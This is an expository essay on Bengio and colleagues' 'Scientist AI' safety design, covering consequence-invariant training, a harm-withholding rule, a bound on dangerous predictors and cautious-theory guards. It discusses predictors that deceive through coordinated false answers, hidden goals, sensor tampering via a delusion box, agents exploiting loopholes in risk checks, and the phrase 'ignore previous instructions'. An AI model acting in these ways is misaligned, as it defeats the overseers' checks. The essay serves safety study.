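The predictor is trained to estimate the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each statement given all the records. To define the posterior, the designers start with a prior, which assigns initial probabilities to theories about how the world works and favours those with short descriptions. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of theories that explain the records well. No computer can do this calculation exactly, so the predictor approximates it. The training loss, which measures the predictor's error, is zero only if every answer matches the posterior.

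Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend on the prior and the evidence, and never on the answers' possible effects. An honest answer can still be wrong. They argue that unjustified confidence becomes rare with enough computing power. For instance, the predictor should seldom report a probability below 1 per cent when the posterior is above 2 per cent. This rarity is measured over the questions people typically ask, so the argument is less reassuring about the unfamiliar plans that a search tends to find.

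To keep the predictor from acquiring a stake, its training must be consequence-invariant, which means that the training loss, the updates to the network and the choice among saved versions must not depend on what happens when its answers are used.

| Practice | Does the rule allow it? |
|---|---|
| penalizing the predictor for departing from the posterior on how depositors would react to a forecast | yes |
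| rewarding answers that users like | no |
| deploying ten versions and keeping the one whose forecasts come true most often | no |
| recording what happened after deployment and using the records to train a later version | yes |

If developers deploy ten versions and keep the most accurate, they may select one that causes bank runs and then predicts them correctly. Training a later version on the new records doesn't reward the earlier one for its influence, but repeated retraining can still settle on a forecast that keeps a crisis going.

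Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement mathematically. If two possible futures are equally probable under the prior, swapping them throughout must not change how training treats a predictor. They illustrate the idea with a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step. If the predictor reports a probability between 25 and 75 per cent, the chance of moving up equals that report, so every report in that range is correct.

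Up and down are mirror images in this example, so a predictor that respects the symmetry and reports 75 per cent when the number is at −3 must report 25 per cent when it is at +3. It can't steer the number to +5 from everywhere, because that would require reporting more than 50 per cent at both positions. But it can steer the number to 0 by reporting 75 per cent below zero and 25 per cent above, a pattern that is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries the world has. Real networks will also break the symmetry through ordinary errors, so Bengio and colleagues require it only of the training process. They acknowledge that even this would be hard for outsiders to check, and that it is still an open question exactly how the mathematical form relates to the plain rule.

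### Withholding an answer

The surrounding code asks the predictor how probable a specified harm is if it releases an answer, and how probable the harm is if it doesn't. It compares the two in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)):

excess = log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld

If the excess reaches a limit α, the code withholds the answer. With α = 0.5, the rule works as follows.

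| Chance of harm if withheld | Chance of harm if released | Excess log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.10 | release |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.69 | withhold |
| 20% | 21% | 0.06 | release |
| 20% | 30% | 0.54 | withhold |

The rule is sensitive to proportional changes when the risk is small. It blocks an answer that adds 0.1 percentage points to a risk of 0.1 per cent, but releases one that adds a full percentage point to a risk of 20 per cent. Designers who care about the expected number of victims might want the opposite.

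Code outside the predictor withholds an answer if its estimated risk exceeds a fixed threshold, like the one that triggers automatic braking, but here people can inspect and change the threshold without altering the predictor. The same code also chooses among self-consistent forecasts, and it may pick the one with the lowest predicted harm as long as it follows a written, audited rule. However, the predictor supplies both the answer and the estimate of its risk, so a single error can affect both the answer and the check on it. Withholding an answer also isn't always safe, because the answer may be a warning.

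Small risks can also add up. Fifty answers that each add 0.1 to the log-odds of harm would all pass, but if their effects accumulated, they would raise a 0.1 per cent chance of harm to about 13 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit on the total risk from all released answers. They assume but do not prove that the withholding rule would keep the exact posterior within that limit.

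### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

With unlimited computing power, the predictor would converge on the posterior, and its safety would follow. A real network does not fully converge, and its remaining errors could by chance hide a serious danger. Bengio and colleagues' central theorem limits the probability of such errors at every stage of training. The designers name a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it with the withholding rule would raise the log-odds of that event above the limit on total risk.

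The proof sorts predictors into bands with similar training loss and shows that

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The two factors are:

- R_shell, the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks' settings are random.
- C_bad, a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction within a band.

In the proof, the chance of a dangerous predictor is the average of the dangerous fractions in the bands, weighted by how often training leads to each band. Each fraction is at most C_bad times its starting value, and no starting value exceeds R_shell, so the chance is at most C_bad × R_shell. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. If C_bad is instead a billion, the bound is 1, which is no help. The theorem is therefore reassuring only if the product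 of the two factors is small, and nobody can calculate either factor in practice.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| the bound holds if training can multiply the dangerous fraction by at most C_bad | proved |
| the exact posterior is consequence-invariant | proved |
| R_shell is small | argued by counting the errors a disaster would need |
| C_bad is small | argued from the lack of any reward for causing harm |
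| the predictor gets close to the posterior on the questions people ask | assumed |
| factual statements keep their intended meaning | assumed, but testable |
| the posterior with the withholding rule is safe enough | assumed |

The counting argument applies only to disasters that need many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, the predictor might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction of predictors that make all 10,000 is 1 in 10^20,000.

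The figure is meant as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the size of the figure depends heavily on the errors being independent. If a network had learned one faulty association that made anything phrased as comfort look harmless, it would make all 10,000 errors together. The relevant figure would then be the chance of that association, which might be 1 in 1,000. The same problem arises when two pedestrian detectors miss the same hard-to-detect objects.

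Bengio and colleagues' partial answer is to give questions about harm a guaranteed share of the training loss. A predictor that underestimated harm everywhere would then have a higher loss and fall into a different band. But squared error penalizes mistakes about small probabilities only lightly, as it did for the pedestrian detector, and the penalty would be even lighter if questions about harm made up only a small share of the loss.

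The paper's central claim is that training without a stake makes dangerous predictors very rare. Bengio and colleagues support it with argument alone and leave empirical tests of the design to future work. They describe how to refute the claim by training many networks and searching among those with similar losses for dangerous ones. Finding many would show that R_shell is not small. A search that found none would not prove the claim, partly because it might fail to recognize a dangerous network.

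### The most cautious plausible theory

The theorem also measures danger by the posterior, which may differ from reality. If the records contain no evidence that a new chemical is toxic, a predictor that matches the posterior may call the chemical safe, and the theorem would not count that predictor as dangerous. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) addresses part of this problem by bounding the true chance of harm when several theories fit the evidence.

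One proposal uses the analogy of a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct, although nobody knows which. Averaging the members' estimates of risk may hide the warning of the only one who foresees a disaster. Using the highest estimate avoids this, but it lets a single absurd theory veto everything. The proposal therefore uses the highest estimate among the theories that remain plausible.

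| Theory | Probability given the evidence | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 8% | 1% |
| C | 2% | 50% |

The average chance of harm is 1.2 per cent. The method ranks the theories by probability and keeps a theory as plausible if it has at least a chosen share of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. With a share of 5 per cent, the method keeps A and B, and the highest estimate is 1 per cent. Lowering the share to 1 per cent adds C and raises the highest estimate to 50 per cent.

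The guarantee holds because, under Bayes' rule, the chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below a fraction δ of its starting value is at most δ. If the true theory starts at 10 per cent, for example, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that it never falls below 0.5 per cent. If it never does, a required share just under 0.5 per cent keeps it among the plausible theories for as long as the system runs, so the highest estimate from those theories is never below the true chance of harm. In the table, that highest estimate is theory C's 50 per cent.

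For independent observations from an unchanging source, a simpler method uses the theory whose probability times its predicted chance of harm is largest. This also selects C. The theorem guarantees that this method is cautious enough once there is enough data, but doesn't specify how much is enough.

Both methods need the true theory to be on the list with a starting probability above zero, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. If no theory on the list includes the way the harm will happen, even the highest estimate may be too low. The Scientist AI relies on the same assumption. Its designers defend the assumption by allowing theories of any length in ordinary language, mathematics and computer code.

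A longer list is more likely to include the true theory but makes the guarantee harder to use. Suppose each extra binary digit in a theory's description halves its starting probability. A true theory 1,000 digits long would start at about 1 in 10^301, and the required share would have to be even smaller. Almost any theory that fits the data would then count as plausible, including some that predict disaster from harmless actions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list this kind of overcaution among their open problems.

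Their experiment shows the same trade-off on a small scale. A simulated agent repeatedly chose among ten levers with unknown average payoffs, for up to 25 turns, and an unusually high payoff set off an explosion that ended the game. A guard blocked any lever whose estimated chance of an explosion was too high. The researchers ran 10,000 games with each version of the guard. When the required share was close to zero, the guard prevented most explosions but blocked almost every action, so the agent earned little. When the share was large, the guard usually underestimated the risk of the most dangerous levers. When the share was in between, the guard performed much like one that averaged the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

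The game had only 1,024 theories, each equally probable at the start, and the true one was always among them. Even so, a 95 per cent guarantee would have needed a share below 0.005 per cent. The experiment tests the rule for choosing a cautious theory, not a trained predictor or whether training without a stake prevents harmful goals.

The method also offers some protection against a delusion box. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the sensors record it. Both fit the evidence equally well until somebody tampers with the sensors, so the method keeps both if the required share is low enough. If the first theory treats tampering as harm, the guard can block the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the falsified records would count as evidence for the second theory.

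### Goals that nobody rewarded

A network might develop goals even if training never rewards it for the consequences of its predictions. To predict people, it has to model how they plan, and the parts that do this might start planning to pursue their own goals. Such a network could answer accurately throughout training and later mislead its users only when doing so would serve those goals.

Bengio and colleagues reply that training on a fixed record gives these goals no advantage. The predictor also keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes a long scheme harder to sustain. A lasting deception would need many mutually consistent false answers, which would either raise the training loss or form a pattern that is rare within its band.

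The reply works well against the motive of Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent, because the predictor cannot make past records easier to explain. It is less convincing for goals that arise as a by-product of ability. Suppose that networks with an internal planner make up one in a million of the random networks in a band, but half of the trained ones, because training easily produces planners. If only planners have harmful goals, and the same share of them do in both groups, then training has multiplied the fraction of networks with harmful goals by 500,000 without rewarding harm.

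C_bad is meant to cover accidental enrichment of this kind, so the example doesn't contradict the theorem, but it does challenge the argument that C_bad is small. Bengio and colleagues propose checking whether quantities that steer training, such as the slope of the loss, can be used to pick out dangerous networks within a band. If they can, training may be selecting for dangerous networks by accident. This is probably the most important experiment to run, because the case for the design depends heavily on the result.

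### Knowledge that stays inside the network

A network's answers may also not reveal what it has learned. AI safety researchers call the task of getting a model to report what it has learned "eliciting latent knowledge". This is hardest for facts that the training data don't settle, because there are no known answers to check the model's reports against.

The Scientist AI's defence is to make the predictor reason through explicit statements and to penalize inconsistent probabilities. Suppose it gives a 90 per cent probability to "this patch disables the password check", and a 95 per cent probability that intruders will get in if the check is disabled. It can't consistently put the chance of an intrusion below 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent. A lower figure would reveal an error even if nobody had tested the patch.

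A predictor could avoid the contradiction by also understating the chance that the patch disables the check. But it would then have to understate everything connected with that claim, including answers that the data do constrain. Bengio and colleagues accept that some knowledge may exist in a form that no sentence expresses, and say their design only partly solves this problem. They argue that the theorem doesn't require a full solution, since hidden knowledge becomes dangerous only if it leads to a coordinated pattern of false answers. This argument again relies on such patterns being rare.

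### An agent built around the predictor

Even a predictor with no goals can be part of a system that has them. In an example from Lu and Bengio, the code around the predictor plans and proposes a software patch. The predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole, and the code compares these estimates with set limits before installing anything. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the whole system is then an agent, but they reply that its goals are written in code that people can read and audit, rather than hidden in a network.

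That is an advantage, but an agent that searches through many plans will still tend to pick ones whose risks the predictor underestimates, as the route planner did. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues ask how to ensure an agent has not learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate, and leave the question open. *Safety from Honesty* also leaves the safety of agents built on the predictor to later work.

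Its theorem excludes other dangers by definition. It doesn't cover honest errors caused by too little data or computing power, or misuse, such as a criminal using accurate predictions of which attack would succeed. It also doesn't cover several predictors that influence one another, or questions designed to trick the system. The way the design sorts its data may give some protection against tricks, because a document containing the words "ignore previous instructions" enters the system as something somebody wrote, not as a command. For the remaining risks, Lu and Bengio recommend further safeguards, such as limits on the system's access to tools, independent checks and human approval of some decisions.

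### Learning causes without acting

A predictor that only studies records may be unable to learn what causes what. Suppose half of a hospital's patients took a drug, and 80 per cent of them recovered, compared with 50 per cent of the others. The drug may have caused the whole difference, or it may have had no effect and doctors gave it to patients who were more likely to recover anyway. If everyone took it, 80 per cent would recover in the first case and 65 per cent in the second.

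If these are the only two explanations and the predictor initially considers them equally probable, it will report 72.5 per cent. More records of the same kind won't change that figure, because both explanations fit them equally well. A trial that assigns the drug at random would show which explanation is correct. The accuracy argument for the Scientist AI assumes that the data eventually reveal everything about causes that observation can reveal. For many questions, that will be true only if somebody runs experiments.

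Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor need not run experiments itself. People or the surrounding code can choose an experiment, and its results can be added to the records used for later training. The predictor can help by forecasting what each experiment would show and what harm it might do. The decision system still chooses where to look, as in the tiger problem. This approach may be slower than letting a system experiment freely, which matters if less cautious developers are competing with those who use this design.

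If the code uses a trained component to choose database searches or other tools, Bengio and colleagues want to define that component's success as a better approximation of the posterior, never as a preferred effect on the world. The component would still have a narrow stake. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent also had accuracy as its only goal, and it used the delusion box. Rewarding the component for what it learns would make it more like their knowledge-seeking agent, which has no lasting use for the box. But that agent values only knowledge, so it would run a harmful experiment if the results were informative enough.
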